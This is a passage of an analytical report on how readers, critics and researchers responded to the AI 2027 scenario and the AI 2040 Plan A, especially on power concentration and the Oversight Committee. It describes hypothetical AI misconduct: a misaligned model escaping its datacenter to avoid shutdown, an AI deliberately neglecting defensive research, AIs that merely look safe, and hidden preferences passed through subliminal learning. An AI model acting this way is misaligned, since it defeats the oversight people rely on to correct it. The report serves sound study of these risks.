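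The *AI 2040 transparency plan* also considers less open arrangements. In one, auditors work inside the data centers but can release very little information. The plan describes this as something like "handing off trust" to the auditors, because people outside couldn't exert meaningful oversight. The public would again depend on a small group with access to the secrets.

Publishing the research would make the plot in Kastner's story much harder. The CEO could not easily train his models on a secret dataset if the company had to disclose its training data and prove that it used nothing else. But the plot might still work. Kastner cites research on "subliminal learning", in which data that looks unrelated to one model's preferences passes them to another model built from the same base. Outsiders could read all of it and find nothing suspicious.

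Plan A would also widen access to the best models, which the committee in AI 2027 largely keeps to itself. It proposes that governments limit the gap between the models companies use internally and those they release. This addresses exclusive access, one of the risk factors in Forethought's report.

In Plan A, a Consortium of governments takes over the committee's role of deciding what is too dangerous. It bans a training practice if most nations, weighted by their bargaining power, generally consider it unsafe. The United States and China enforce the agreement through "mutually assured compute destruction", meaning that each could destroy the other's AI computing power only by accepting the destruction of its own. Plan A aims to keep everything reversible during the slowdown, unlike the treaty in AI 2027, which no later order can override.

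In Plan A's epilogue, everyone also gets a share of space, instead of two AIs dividing it between themselves. One reader estimated each share at about a ten-billionth of the resources humanity could reach.

### Whether the plan itself concentrates power

Some readers thought the plan would give governments dangerous powers. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on LessWrong, welcomes the transparency rules and the narrower gap between insiders and the public. But its writer considers the plan only half a deal, because it explains in detail how governments can monitor and destroy each other's computers but not how they should settle disagreements before resorting to that.

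The Consortium makes wise decisions in the scenario, such as pausing development of more capable AI at one point. The critic sees little reason to expect this from a body that follows the balance of power. AI 2027 is vague about how the committee votes, and Plan A has a similar gap at the international level. A Plan A co-author replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would gladly accept a better design. The co-author argued that even the loose version is a significant improvement on the status quo.

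The critic is also alarmed by surveillance. Governments would have physical access to most of what people do with AI, in a world where nearly all work and politics runs on it. The plan allows some AI use with zero data retention, meaning the company doesn't store what users write, but only on a limited scale. The fully private category could use as much computing power as 100,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. A category with a weaker, probabilistic guarantee could use 100 million, and a category with no guarantee 100 billion, a million times as much as the fully private one. The plan also bans further advanced models with openly published weights, so people couldn't avoid monitoring by running such a model on their own machines.

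The threat of destruction is meant to stop the United States and China from cheating each other on AI development. If one government reads its own citizens' conversations, the other has little reason to risk its own computers to stop it. The committee's rules in AI 2027 similarly do little to protect the public.

The author answered that surveillance would be even worse under alternatives with more racing, because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would know less about it. The author added that the plan would still work without the ban on open weights and with much more private use. Another participant expected companies to compete on privacy, and European governments to build trustworthy audits so they could use the same AI for state secrets without spying on each other. The critic doubted that foreign citizens would get access to a system built for governments.

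A commenter argued more generally that every plan that avoids concentrating power has a neighboring plan, identical except that the people carrying it out keep the power. They would always prefer the neighboring plan, so China, for example, might accept Plan A without its privacy rules. The author replied that there are degrees of concentration. Transparency helps prevent power grabs, so some governments in a consortium would be real democracies, and such a consortium is "way less bad than a single global dictator". But the author agreed that advanced AI concentrates power by default, and thought that Plan S, a complete and permanent pause, might do better than Plan A.

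The neighboring-plan argument applies to almost any institution, including a constitution, so it matters how many people would have to collude and who could find out. In AI 2027, a majority of the committee might be enough, and they could meet in secret. Plan A is substantially better because taking over the whole arrangement would require several governments and companies to cooperate while outsiders could read their research. The weak point is again the privacy rules, which a single government could drop for its own citizens with little help.

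The author's answer also depends on smaller democracies having real influence. The critic doubted that they would, because China would object to being outvoted. The critic also could not tell which parts of the plan were predictions and which were hopes. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a reply to another critic, the authors concede that they wish they had separated description from recommendation better, a difficulty they consider inherent in writing a recommendation as a story. One commenter on that reply agreed that Krier had misrepresented the authors' views on whether a central planner is desirable, but thought other points were real disagreements about how the policies would turn out.

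Another objection is that the plan could help a dictatorship last forever. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum worried that China's government might receive a fraction of the universe and rule as many as 10^52 future people there. AI 2027 avoids this by having AIs help overthrow the Chinese government. A plan that needs China's agreement can't include that, and any deal China would accept probably has to leave its leaders with considerable power.

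The author who answered the critic was saddened that people assumed the team cared only about AI takeover and was willing to concentrate power to prevent it. The author conceded that some people in AI safety had proposed basically that in the past, and thought Anthropic's and OpenAI's current plans were as bad or worse. But the team had thought a lot about power concentration and hoped the plan would make this clear. It wasn't clear to everyone. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes the authors as primarily concerned about AI takeover, and its writer adds extreme power concentration as another risk to which the argument applies.

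## What reviewers, interviewers and exercise players took from it

Most critics of AI 2027 argued about its dates. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, noted this in a July 2025 response about a different issue, which Kokotajlo (2025) reposted with comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. Reviewers who discussed the Oversight Committee mostly gave it a few lines, and they disagreed about what was wrong with it.

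The earliest reactions came within a week. On 8 April, Alexander's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025) listed what he had learned from working on the scenario. *Thoughts on AI 2027* appeared a day later from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about superintelligence, though the review gives only its writer's opinions. In May, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025) and the US vice president in *JD Vance on his faith and Trump’s most controversial policies*. In August, SE Gyges published *AGI Probably Not 2027* (2025), a hostile section-by-section critique. Inference Magazine's review summarises both endings. 80,000 Hours interviewed Kokotajlo again in 2026.

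These are well-known responses and a few others found by searching, so they can show what some prominent readers noticed but not how common each reaction was. All are in English, and nearly all come from people who already followed AI closely. They exclude anyone who started worrying about coups after reading AI 2027 but never wrote about it.

| Reaction | Main subject | The committee or a human power grab |
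|---|---|---|
| Alexander, April 2025 | Lessons about hacking, research speed, persuasion and other topics | Passing references to techno-feudalism and autocrats |
| MIRI, April 2025 | AI escaping human control | Finds the committee plausible, with short remarks on oligarchy and a third Trump term |
| Douthat with Kokotajlo, May 2025 | The speed of AI progress and what superintelligence would mean | Not in the headlines, which are about AI domination and lost jobs |
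| Douthat with Vance, May 2025 | Religion and politics, with some questions on AI | Not in Vance's answer about a pause |
| Buterin, July 2025 | Defending people against a hostile AI | Opposes a single AI "hegemon" but doesn't discuss the committee |
| Gyges, August 2025 | AI 2027 as a pitch for OpenAI | Argues that a real threat of dictatorship should have been the main subject |
| Inference Magazine | Review of the scenario | Names the committee and notes that power centralises |
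| 80,000 Hours, 2026 | Kokotajlo's new plan | The introduction calls the concentration of power irreversible |

Shorter pieces suggest what other people remembered. *Are Fast AI Takeoffs Possible?*, a 2025 personal blog post written by someone who had spent a full day on the scenario, recommended it for thinking about how coding, hacking, research, computing power, AI agents and geopolitics might interact. In July 2026 the biosecurity newsletter *Five Things* recalled it as a forecast of AI development in terms of geopolitics. Both descriptions are accurate, but geopolitics concerns shifts of power between countries and doesn't cover the question the committee raises about who holds power within one.

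### Scott Alexander's list of updates

Alexander's post is the closest thing to a direct report of a changed mind, because he wrote it to list what he updated on. None of its ten headings is about coups, but one, "Ten people on the inside", concerns a small group with a lot of influence. He argues there that if AI develops as fast as it does in the scenario, there won't be time for a grassroots campaign or safety legislation. Whether the AI is safe will then depend on the company's leaders, its alignment team and how much the other employees complain.

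He concludes that safety-minded people should perhaps join AI companies instead of quitting them, though he warns that he hasn't checked this with experts. He also wants companies to publish safety cases, documents arguing that a system is safe to use. Publishing them would raise the number of people examining a company's plans from tens to hundreds.

These insiders are roughly the same people as the closed group that knows about Agent-2. Alexander worries that ten people might miss a misaligned AI, but he doesn't discuss under that heading what they might do with an aligned one. Safety cases would help less with the second risk, since an AI can follow its Spec perfectly and still serve the CEO.

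His remarks on persuasion are closer to the subject. If an AI is superhumanly persuasive, he writes, whoever controls it has unprecedented political power, and if autocrats control it, "guess we all love Big Brother now". He also imagines ordinary people consulting superhuman forecasters, which might all warn of approaching techno-feudalism and agree on how to prevent it. These remarks are part of a long list of technologies that could change the world after superintelligence, which also includes lie detectors and higher human IQs.

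Alexander's post has no heading on coups, but it lists only his updates, so it would leave out any worry about coups he already had. One commenter on his blog recalled that Alexander put the chance of doom at 20%, and that he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the other 80% included techno-feudal and surveillance states he would be very unhappy about. The post is therefore weak evidence either way about whether AI 2027 made Alexander, one of its writers, more worried about human rulers.

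### MIRI on the committee

The MIRI reviewer mostly agrees with AI 2027 about the danger from AI itself. The reviewer thinks humans will most likely lose control of Earth in 2028, and considers the Race ending the only realistic one of the two. To the reviewer, the committee "seems plausible", and so does partial nationalization through defense contracts with strict requirements. The reviewer also appreciates the detailed treatment of power dynamics inside the merged project.

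The reviewer is more skeptical about how the committee gets there. He or she argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are closely matched and will probably stay so, because researchers change jobs, talk at parties and publish results, and because companies need to release models to attract investors and staff. The reviewer therefore expects an AI like Agent-2 to be an open secret, with competitors less than two months behind. Congress and the courts would then be more likely than in the scenario to find out what was happening, and no single company would be so dominant before a merger.

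MIRI's reviewer expects the politics to be worse than in the scenario, and thinks the lack of partisanship before the 2028 election "smells like hopium" (wishful thinking). If AI is going well and the government is this involved, the reviewer expects Donald Trump to run for a third term. The reviewer thinks this would either split the country so badly that cooperation on AI breaks down, or lead Trump to have the AIs do whatever is necessary to get him re-elected.

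The Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, so this would be a power grab by a head of state with obedient AI. It is the most specific prediction of a human takeover in these reactions, and it takes up two sentences of a long review. The reviewer adds that even if things go well, problems with the division of power "could go very poorly", then concludes by discussing slowing down and working together.

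The reviewer doesn't report any change of mind about power concentration, and calls most of the disagreements with AI 2027 quibbles that leave the big picture unchanged. The brief treatment of it makes sense for someone who expects misaligned AI to win, since who sits on the committee matters much less if the committee soon loses control.

### Buterin, Kokotajlo and the single hegemon

Buterin grants for the sake of argument that a misaligned AI gets far ahead, but questions whether it could kill everyone. The Race ending has cures for cancer and aging by 2029, so he thinks ordinary people should have much better defenses by then. He estimates that cleaner air, immediate detection of infections and stronger immune systems could together reduce the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 10 to 20. He makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion, and wants people to have AIs that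 run on their own devices and are explicitly loyal to them.

None of this works if the attacker also runs the defenses. One of his conditions is that local authorities control physical security and aren't all controlled by one AI. He worries that governments could get lazy and depend on a single supplier. He therefore rejects the common view that the only safe path is to build one dominant AI, align it and make sure it wins, since nobody could resist it if it later turned out to be misaligned.

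Buterin proposes these defenses only against AI takeover, but they would also hinder a human ruler. If police forces, military units and citizens had AIs from separate sources, a committee that wanted to keep power could not count on all of them to obey. Davidson and his colleagues recommend several suppliers of military AI for that reason. Buterin reached a similar policy without starting from the risk of coups.

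Kokotajlo agreed with him about the hegemon but argued that no independent company would be left to build the defenses by the time people needed them. He imagines a merger in the Race ending too, although the text doesn't describe one. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of each other. Even then, he thinks aligning an AI would set a company back by more than three months.

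Davidson, who joined the discussion, thought a six-month lag would be fine, since rolling out physical infrastructure takes years. He also saw Buterin's argument as a reason not to centralize AI in one project, which he believed Kokotajlo supported. Elsewhere in the comments, Kokotajlo said he wanted international coordination to govern AI, which he considered "one hegemon" only in the sense that the UN Security Council is one. A political science student replied that the Security Council was the problem, because five countries have a permanent veto and would use it against any treaty that threatened them.

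Davidson suggested a way for OpenBrain's employees to catch an AI that was deliberately neglecting defensive research. They could ask it for the 50 most promising projects, have human experts draw up their own list, and check whether the AI had left out any great ideas. Kokotajlo replied by applying the same test to OpenAI. Suppose many people want to avoid a world in which the leaders of a company or two and the President form a "junta or Oversight Committee" with unaccountable power. They could ask outside experts for the ten best ways to prevent this and compare the list with what OpenAI is doing. He thought it quite plausible that OpenAI would be doing none of the ten, and that nothing would happen as a result.

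Finnveden objected that the effect of pressure depends on who applies it. A few nonprofits would have little effect on OpenAI, but most of civil society and the US government together would have a lot. He thought OpenBrain's employees had the stronger kind of influence over their AIs. Kokotajlo conceded that this would be true if the whole company distrusted the AI, but he had been imagining that only a few employees were suspicious and the leaders trusted it.

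His wording is much harsher than the mostly benevolent committee in AI 2027 would suggest. But he uses the junta to explain a point about misaligned AI, and he assumes that his readers already find the junta alarming. Kokotajlo, Davidson and Finnveden had all published on power grabs before, so their exchange is not evidence that the concern was reaching new people.

Mowshowitz called Buterin's critiques good in *AI #125* and wrote his own reply. Another reader wrote *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*, an alternative scenario inspired by Buterin. Its introduction suggests that people may be better at coordinating and defending themselves than AI 2027 depicts.

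### Gyges on the buried danger

Gyges thinks pretty much every important detail of AI 2027 is wrong, and reads OpenBrain as a lightly fictionalized OpenAI and the scenario as a version of OpenAI's pitch to investors. Gyges suggests that Kokotajlo can't see outside his former employer's way of thinking, but doesn't accuse him of promoting the company on purpose. On this reading, the merger is a corporate fantasy in which the government shuts down a company's competitors and sells it their computers.

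Gyges ridicules the idea that anybody could seriously contemplate conquering the world by November 2027. But Gyges also argues, without sarcasm, that if the authors fear OpenAI is trying to establish a dictatorship, they have a responsibility to say so clearly, and it "should probably be the main event". A reader defended AI 2027 by pointing to its two collapsed boxes, on power grabs and on who rules the future, and to the links for further reading. Gyges replied that this "buries the lede extremely badly" for a danger of this size.

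Gyges is right about the emphasis. A plot to rule the country would matter more to most people than the speed of algorithmic progress, and readers can easily leave a box unopened. But Gyges treats a forecast about a fictional company as an accusation against a real one. Gyges fairly infers from Sutskever's email that world domination had been on people's minds at OpenAI for a while, but Sutskever was warning against it.

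Kokotajlo was ill when Gyges's critique came up on LessWrong. He encouraged the reader to post the rebuttal independently and said only that he disagreed with most of the critique.

### What Vance said about a pause

Vance told Douthat that he had read Kokotajlo's paper but hadn't listened to the podcast. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, short of a full Skynet scenario. Vance said he didn't know. He feared that if the United States paused and China didn't, Americans could find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

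In his answer, Vance worries about domination by a foreign government and doesn't mention a small group of Americans gaining too much power. Fear of foreign domination also helps persuade the characters in AI 2027 to accept the merger, so a reader who takes away only the race from the scenario could become more willing to put AI under a single authority.

Gyges thought this had happened to readers in general. In the story, the race with China drives the plot and only American AI ever turns out to be aligned, so making AI safe and beating China look like the same goal. Gyges concluded that if the authors wanted the White House to take a pause seriously, they had failed completely. (The critique also suspects them of flattering Vance with the unnamed Vice President who wins in 2028.)

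Another reader found this uncharitable, arguing that American policymakers had been preoccupied with China for more than a decade, so Vance didn't get the idea of a race from AI 2027. The reader thought that getting a vice president to discuss a pause without dismissing it was an excellent result for one piece of writing. Both interpretations depend on what Vance thought before he read the scenario, which he didn't say in his answer. He didn't attribute his uncertainty about a pause or his fear of China to AI 2027.

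### The dispute over the "good" ending

AI 2027 describes its Slowdown ending as a forecast of how people might muddle through, not as a recommended plan. Whether this is an adequate reply depends on the objection.

Gyges objects that the ending is vague about who controls the AI, and that whatever authority the committee has never seriously inconveniences OpenBrain. Gyges also calls the government's surveillance system a panopticon and says that the text "flirts with authoritarian ideas" without confronting them. Some of the wording supports this complaint. After the election the Vice President announces a new era, and AI 2027 adds: "For once, nobody doubts he is right." Inference Magazine is more reserved, putting the word "better" in quotation marks and mentioning job losses and the centralisation of power among the results.

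The AI 2027 team's reply answers the charge that they want a committee to rule. People often forecast things they dislike, and the team later said it found this part of the ending less than desirable. But the reply doesn't answer the complaint about presentation. As Gyges argued, readers broadly take the piece as a recommendation, whatever the team intended. A forecast can report that the characters are celebrating and still make it obvious that they may be wrong to celebrate. AI 2027 does this mostly in the boxes and footnotes, while the main story ends happily.

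MIRI's reviewer instead complains that the ending depends on "wildly optimistic miracles". The reviewer thinks Agent-4 would have read AI 2027 itself, would know that a committee might shut it down, and would escape from its datacenter as a precaution. The 6–4 vote to slow down would then come too late. The reviewer also doubts that Trump or Xi Jinping would take misalignment so seriously. They would want to stay in control, but because they are used to leading people, they would probably ask for better oversight instead of a fundamentally different kind of AI.

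The reviewer also warns that if developers keep selecting the AIs that look safe, they may end up with AIs that are good at looking safe. If one country stopped and returned to older models, the other would overtake it. If both stopped, people who wanted to go faster could take the models to a third country. The reviewer believes only a global moratorium is likely to work.

The authors' reply works better against this objection, because an ending written to keep humans in control has to include as much luck as that requires. The reviewer accepts that the authors didn't intend the ending to be realistic, but suspects that they consider it more realistic than it is. Calling it a forecast of muddling through doesn't resolve this. Without a probability for muddling through, a reader could easily conclude that a few months' delay would probably be enough.

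The two objections would also lead to different revisions. If MIRI's reviewer is right, the ending should make success look much less likely, and the committee's rules are secondary. If alignment could go as well as it does in the story, the important question is who commands the AI, and the boxes on power should be in the main text. Gyges doesn't believe the technical forecast, but thinks anyone who does should lead with the political danger.

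Some readers didn't believe the politics either. One of them told Kokotajlo, in the discussion of *AGI Probably Not 2027*, that the scenario's executive branch has implausible foresight. MIRI's prediction of a third term is a similar criticism. The authors' reply makes this kind of criticism harder to answer, because a forecast, unlike a plan, needs a reason why officials would behave decently. AI 2027 credits idealism and the fear of leaks, but the reviewer evidently doesn't expect either to restrain Trump.

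Buterin questions what happens after the humans win. Even if the United States slows down and the method works, he doesn't see how humanity's survival would stop depending on one superintelligent mind staying aligned. The committee's rules don't help, because its members depend on that mind too. Calling the ending only a forecast doesn't answer his objection, but Kokotajlo also dislikes relying on a single hegemon.

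### The tabletop exercises

The AI Futures Project has run its tabletop exercise over 30 times. A session lasts about four hours and has 8 to 14 players, who have included congressional staff and researchers from AI companies. Their views on coups could matter a great deal. In the exercise, players decide what a company or a government would do without knowing how the scenario will end.

The group has repeatedly seen governments in the exercise cede power to the leading company. In those cases, power becomes concentrated because officials do nothing, and no player has to plot a coup. MIRI's reviewer was curious about the full distribution of outcomes and encouraged Kokotajlo to compile statistics from his notes. No such statistics seem to be public, so it is unclear how often someone playing a CEO or a President has tried to seize control, or how often it worked.

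A count would still need careful interpretation. The authors used the exercises to write AI 2027, so a session that ends in rule by a committee doesn't independently confirm the forecast. Players also risk nothing, and some may seize power because it makes the game more interesting, so the exercises are a poor guide to how often real executives would try to seize power.

The exercises could be a better guide to whether people change their minds. A congressional aide who has just watched a friendly colleague take over the country in a game may well find the danger easier to imagine. The organisers could test this by asking players before the session, straight afterwards and a few months later how likely they think a coup is. They would also need to ask about AI takeover, since players might leave more worried in general.

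## What citations, programmes and surveys show about its influence

Researchers could ask readers of AI 2027 about coups before and after they read it, as they could with players before and after the exercises. They would also have to question people who hadn't read it, since a new worry about coups might come from Forethought's report, a podcast or the news.

Without such a measurement, evidence could come from researchers or donors who name AI 2027 as the reason for their interest in coups, or who cite it for a claim about coups. Citing it for the arrival date of superhuman coders wouldn't count. A rise in attention to coups would also be evidence if other causes didn't explain it, for instance if it occurred among people who had seen the scenario but never heard of Forethought.

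General opinion polls are a poor way to detect such a rise, because worry about one particular misuse of AI could spread quite far without showing up in them. The AI Futures Project expected only 4% of people to name AI in Gallup's "most important problem" poll in response to the advanced hacking AIs of 2027, partly because the poll's results rarely change much. Climate change had just scored 1%.

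### How many people it reached

A few weeks after publication, the AI Futures Project counted almost a million visitors to its website and 166,000 views of its interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Members of the team had given talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI. In a funding appeal updated in September 2025, the group reported about a million unique visitors. Both visitor counts are the group's own rounded figures, so they can't show how much the audience grew over the summer.

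By late December 2025, 80,000 Hours' video about the scenario had 8.9 million views, far more than the 15,000 to 50,000 the organisation had expected. People had spent 1.4 million hours watching it. The video cost around $160,000 including staff time, or 11 cents per hour watched. The topic seems to do well whoever covers it. The BBC World Service's own video on AI 2027 was unusually successful, and one YouTuber's version did about eight times as well as her average.

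These figures show that many people encountered the scenario, but they are much weaker evidence of what those people took from it. A website visit may last ten seconds, and view counts include repeat views by the same person. Some of the video's early audience also came from a newsletter that 80,000 Hours sent to 500,000 people, who were presumably more interested in such topics than most.

Dividing the hours by the views gives about nine and a half minutes per view, and 80,000 Hours reports that the average view covered 29% of the video. If the video roughly follows the order of the text, a typical viewer left long before the Oversight Committee appears. The average doesn't show how many views reached the end, though. If just one in ten did, that would still be 890,000 views, a large audience for an argument about power.

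Viewers gave the video 97.3% positive ratings, but they might have liked it for its production quality, which many commenters praised. The main complaints that 80,000 Hours lists are about the contest between the United States and China, speculation, alarmism, and too much faith in what AI can do, and none is about a human takeover. The early criticism that the AI Futures Project collected was similarly about forecasting dates, China, tariffs and bottlenecks in research. People may still have noticed the committee, since those who found that part convincing had no reason to complain about it.

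80,000 Hours says it has no good data on who watches or whether the videos change anyone's behavior. It guesses that an hour of watching is worth between a three-hundredth and a third of an hour reading its website. The 1.4 million hours would then be worth between 4,700 and 467,000 hours of reading. The video team tested titles and thumbnails on viewers and considers this crucial to the video's success, but it reports no comparable test of what viewers believed afterwards.

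The tabletop exercises have reached far fewer people, but the evidence about them is slightly better. By September 2025, the AI Futures Project had run about 35 exercises with 8 to 14 players each. That makes 280 to 490 places, some of which may have gone to repeat players. Two people told the group that an exercise had caused them to shift their career path, a change in behavior that page views cannot show. However, neither statement, as the group reports it, mentions coups, and the group reported them in a fundraising appeal.

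The appeal raised $4.49 million, with $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on long-term risks, and $3.05 million from private donors. That same month, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public grant round on AI-enabled power concentration. It was worth $4 million, slightly less than the forecasting group had raised, although more money was available privately. The donors may have cared about coups, among other things, but they were funding the group's work in general.

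### Who cites what

Few people are in a position to cite AI 2027 in serious work on coups. In *Extreme power concentration*, an 80,000 Hours guide for people choosing a career, Rose Hadshar counts a few dozen people at a handful of organisations working to reduce the risk, and fewer working on it full time. Hadshar also co-wrote Forethought's report with two others. Her announcement, *New 80k problem profile*, describes the guide as mainly for newcomers and one of the only write-ups of the overall risk. If AI 2027 had become a standard reference on the subject, newcomers would most likely find it cited in the guide.

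Hadshar (2025) published the guide in April and updated it in December. The reading list in 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs*, which appears to be the earlier version, begins with Forethought's report. In the later version, Hadshar again lists the report first among the works on power grabs and refers readers to it for countermeasures such as alignment audits. She mentions AI 2027 there only in the title of an interview with Kokotajlo, which she recommends for its discussion of Plan A.

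She does recommend Kastner's story about a CEO who takes over the world. Newcomers who follow her list will read two pieces by or about the AI 2027 group, both written after the scenario. AI 2027 could have influenced the guide through Kastner, but his story also draws heavily on Forethought's report.

80,000 Hours spent about 450 staff hours on the video, so it hadn't overlooked the scenario. It more likely left the scenario out because a career guide needs detailed arguments and remedies, and Forethought's report has many more of both. Writers usually cite whatever best supports a claim, even if something else first got them interested. The lack of citations is therefore only modest evidence that AI 2027 had little effect on people working on the risk of coups.

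In one part of the guide, Hadshar invents a story that looks a lot like AI 2027. The US government, afraid that China will overtake it, consolidates all American AI development under a secret "Oversight Council" of officials and company executives. The leading company, Apex AI, gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. In 2032 the President proposes blocking Apex's merger with a rival, but the council's economic models predict collapse and the proposal fails. By 2035 the executives could seize the council, but they don't need to, because their AIs already influence every major decision.

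The council's name, its membership and the fear of China closely match AI 2027's Oversight Committee, and Hadshar could have borrowed them because she was one of the scenario's reviewers. Other details, especially the AIs that secretly favor one company, are closer to Forethought's report and Kastner's story. Hadshar doesn't credit anyone for the council, and two people who expect the government to merge the companies could each have imagined a joint board to run the merged company. Even if she did borrow it, AI 2027 would have given her an illustration for a worry she already had, since she was already studying coups with Davidson and Finnveden.

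Davidson discussed the report for two hours on AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, and neither he nor the host, Daniel Filan, mentioned AI 2027. Filan thinks many of his listeners do technical alignment research, so his audience had mainly worried about misalignment. The two men illustrated the danger with examples from Ghana, Venezuela and Hungary, and with imagined presidents and robot armies. If AI 2027's committee had become the usual example of power concentration by August 2025, it might well have come up in two hours. But the interview was about another group's report, and Filan may have kept to that.

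Programmes for people entering the field also depend more on Forethought than on the AI Futures Project. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) describes plans for fellowships and events to build up research and policy fields around its own ideas. Longview and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) both recommend Forethought to donors. The 80,000 Hours website has a form for anyone who wants to work on power concentration, and Forethought reads the answers and sometimes helps with funding or mentorship. The 80,000 Hours guide lists six interested organisations, including Forethought, Apollo Research and Redwood Research. The list is only a selection and doesn't include the AI Futures Project.

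Someone could become interested in coups because of AI 2027 even if the records of their work mention only Forethought. Application forms could easily capture this influence by asking people what first got them interested.

Outside this small field, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has a section on avoiding concentration of power. More than 900 people and 313 organisations have signed the declaration, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist. The section opposes AI monopolies, bailouts for AI companies and anything that would irreversibly limit humanity's options, and calls for democratic support for major changes to work and society. It mentions neither AI 2027 nor Forethought, which is not very surprising because the declaration is a list of short principles without references.

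| Work | Date | AI 2027 | Forethought's report | Purpose of the citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours on power grabs | 2025 | Not among the first entries in the reading list | Yes, first entry | Further reading on coups |
| AXRP interview with Davidson | August 2025 | No | Yes, the subject of the interview | How coups could happen and how to prevent them |
| Forethought on fellowships and events | 2025 | Not named in the plans | Covered only by "our ideas" | Building a field around Forethought's research |
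| 80,000 Hours on extreme power concentration | Updated December 2025, with later additions | Only in the title of an interview | Yes, several times | Report: routes to a coup and countermeasures. Interview: Plan A |
| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | March 2026 | No | No | None |

None of these works cites AI 2027 for a claim about coups. But the table has only five rows, two of them are from 80,000 Hours, and people from Forethought wrote or supplied most of the content in the first four. They were likely to cite their own report at least as often as somebody else's scenario. A sample of work by people with no connection to Forethought would be a fairer test.

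### Rankings and polls

Davidson told AXRP that AI-enabled coups are perhaps the second most important risk from AI, behind AI takeover and ahead of terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Because so few people work on coups, he thinks additional effort would do more good there than on AI takeover. He put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, roughly the same as his figure for AI takeover, and called the number "very made up". He arrived at it by supposing that two of the necessary steps might each have a 40% chance, which gives 16%, and then wondered whether it should be higher because either a company or a President could carry out a coup.

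80,000 Hours ranks the risks similarly. Its top-rated problem is AI systems that seek power for themselves, but it also counts extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, even though few people work on it. Its website menu lists both as "core problems". However, the views of 80,000 Hours and Davidson can't replace a survey of the field, particularly since one of Davidson's co-authors wrote the organisation's guide.

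It is unclear whether anyone has surveyed AI safety researchers on how they rank power concentration against misalignment, and what has changed their minds since early 2025. Hadshar cites a survey of researchers who had published in leading AI journals, but for their forecasts of when AI will automate human work, which don't show how they rank the two dangers.

The public has at least answered some related questions. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against an unregulated race to superintelligence, questioned 1,004 likely American voters online on 19 and 20 February 2026. According to Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), the margin of error was 4.7 percentage points. For several subjects, respondents chose between two opposing statements:

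| Subject | Preferred by most | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of power | Prevent AI monopolies and share the benefits broadly: 69% | Concentration is natural, and policy shouldn't punish size: 16% |
| Human control | Keep AI under human control, with people able to stop it: 77% | Give AI more independence for speed and scale: 11% |

These results do not show that voters worry more about losing control of AI than about concentrated power, because voters never had to choose between the two. Many probably picked the first statement both times. The percentages also depend on how attractive the alternatives were. "Concentration is natural" is a familiar view about business that some conservatives and economists would defend, whereas few people have a settled reason to want AI to be more independent. A different pair of alternatives could have reversed the order.

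The question about human control doesn't cover the danger of the Slowdown ending, where humans still control AI but only a very small group of them does. A voter could strongly support human control without ever having considered which people would have it.

The question about concentration covers monopolies, antitrust and who gets the benefits, which are mostly economic matters. Someone who wants to break up large technology companies may have no opinion about robot armies. Another result is slightly closer to political power, with 72% agreeing that AI companies must not have undue influence over the rules that govern them. None of the published questions mentions coups or AI 2027.

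The poll shows that voters in both parties would be receptive to a warning about concentrated power. Majorities of both Trump and Harris voters supported the principles, though support was somewhat lower among Trump voters. The poll can't show where these opinions came from, because the Future of Life Institute asked the questions only once, ten months after AI 2027 came out, and there is no earlier result for comparison. The institute also wrote the statements to test principles it was promoting, and another pollster might have made the alternatives sound more appealing.

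### Other explanations for the attention

The simplest explanation for the specialists' interest is Forethought's own work, which began before AI 2027 came out. The citations are what one would expect if AI 2027 had never existed. AI 2027 could also have interested people in the topic, who then cited Forethought's report, but nothing in the citations favors that explanation.

An earlier paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*, probably explains another part of the interest. Jan Kulveit and colleagues published it in January 2025, before either work appeared. It argues that people could slowly lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, even if nobody tries to seize power. Hadshar notes that the same process could leave a few people with extreme power while everybody else loses theirs. She recommends the paper along with other work on economic dominance, such as an essay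 on what happens when governments no longer depend on their citizens' labor.

This could account for much of the concern about wealth and weakened governments. It poorly explains the interest in secret loyalties or military AI that obeys one person, because those require someone to act deliberately. 80,000 Hours treats the two subjects separately and lists gradual disempowerment under "emerging priorities".

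People who followed the news in 2025 could easily have started to worry about a President or a CEO with obedient AI without reading a scenario. Davidson told AXRP that many commentators saw checks and balances being removed "to a very large extent" in the United States, and he mentioned friction between Trump and the military over the use of troops to deter protests. He cited Elon Musk as an example of a company leader using AI for political influence, saying that Musk was altering the chatbot Grok's instructions to make it promote views he likes.

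Politics is the most serious rival explanation for any change in public opinion, since millions of people saw the news and few of them would have read a long report from Forethought. This makes a simple before-and-after comparison almost useless. If Americans were more worried about concentrated power in 2026 than in 2024, many other events in that period could explain the change.

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by studying the video's audience. The video took about nine weeks to make, so 80,000 Hours can't have released it before June 2025, more than a month after AI 2027 and Forethought's report came out. 80,000 Hours believes that the video's viewers are much less likely than its website's readers to be people it was already trying to reach. A researcher could recruit people who hadn't seen the video, show it to a random half, and ask everyone a month later about AI takeover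 and about coups. Both halves would have been exposed to the same news. The researcher could also ask the viewers who controls the AI at the end, because those who don't remember that a committee does are unlikely to have learned to fear that outcome.
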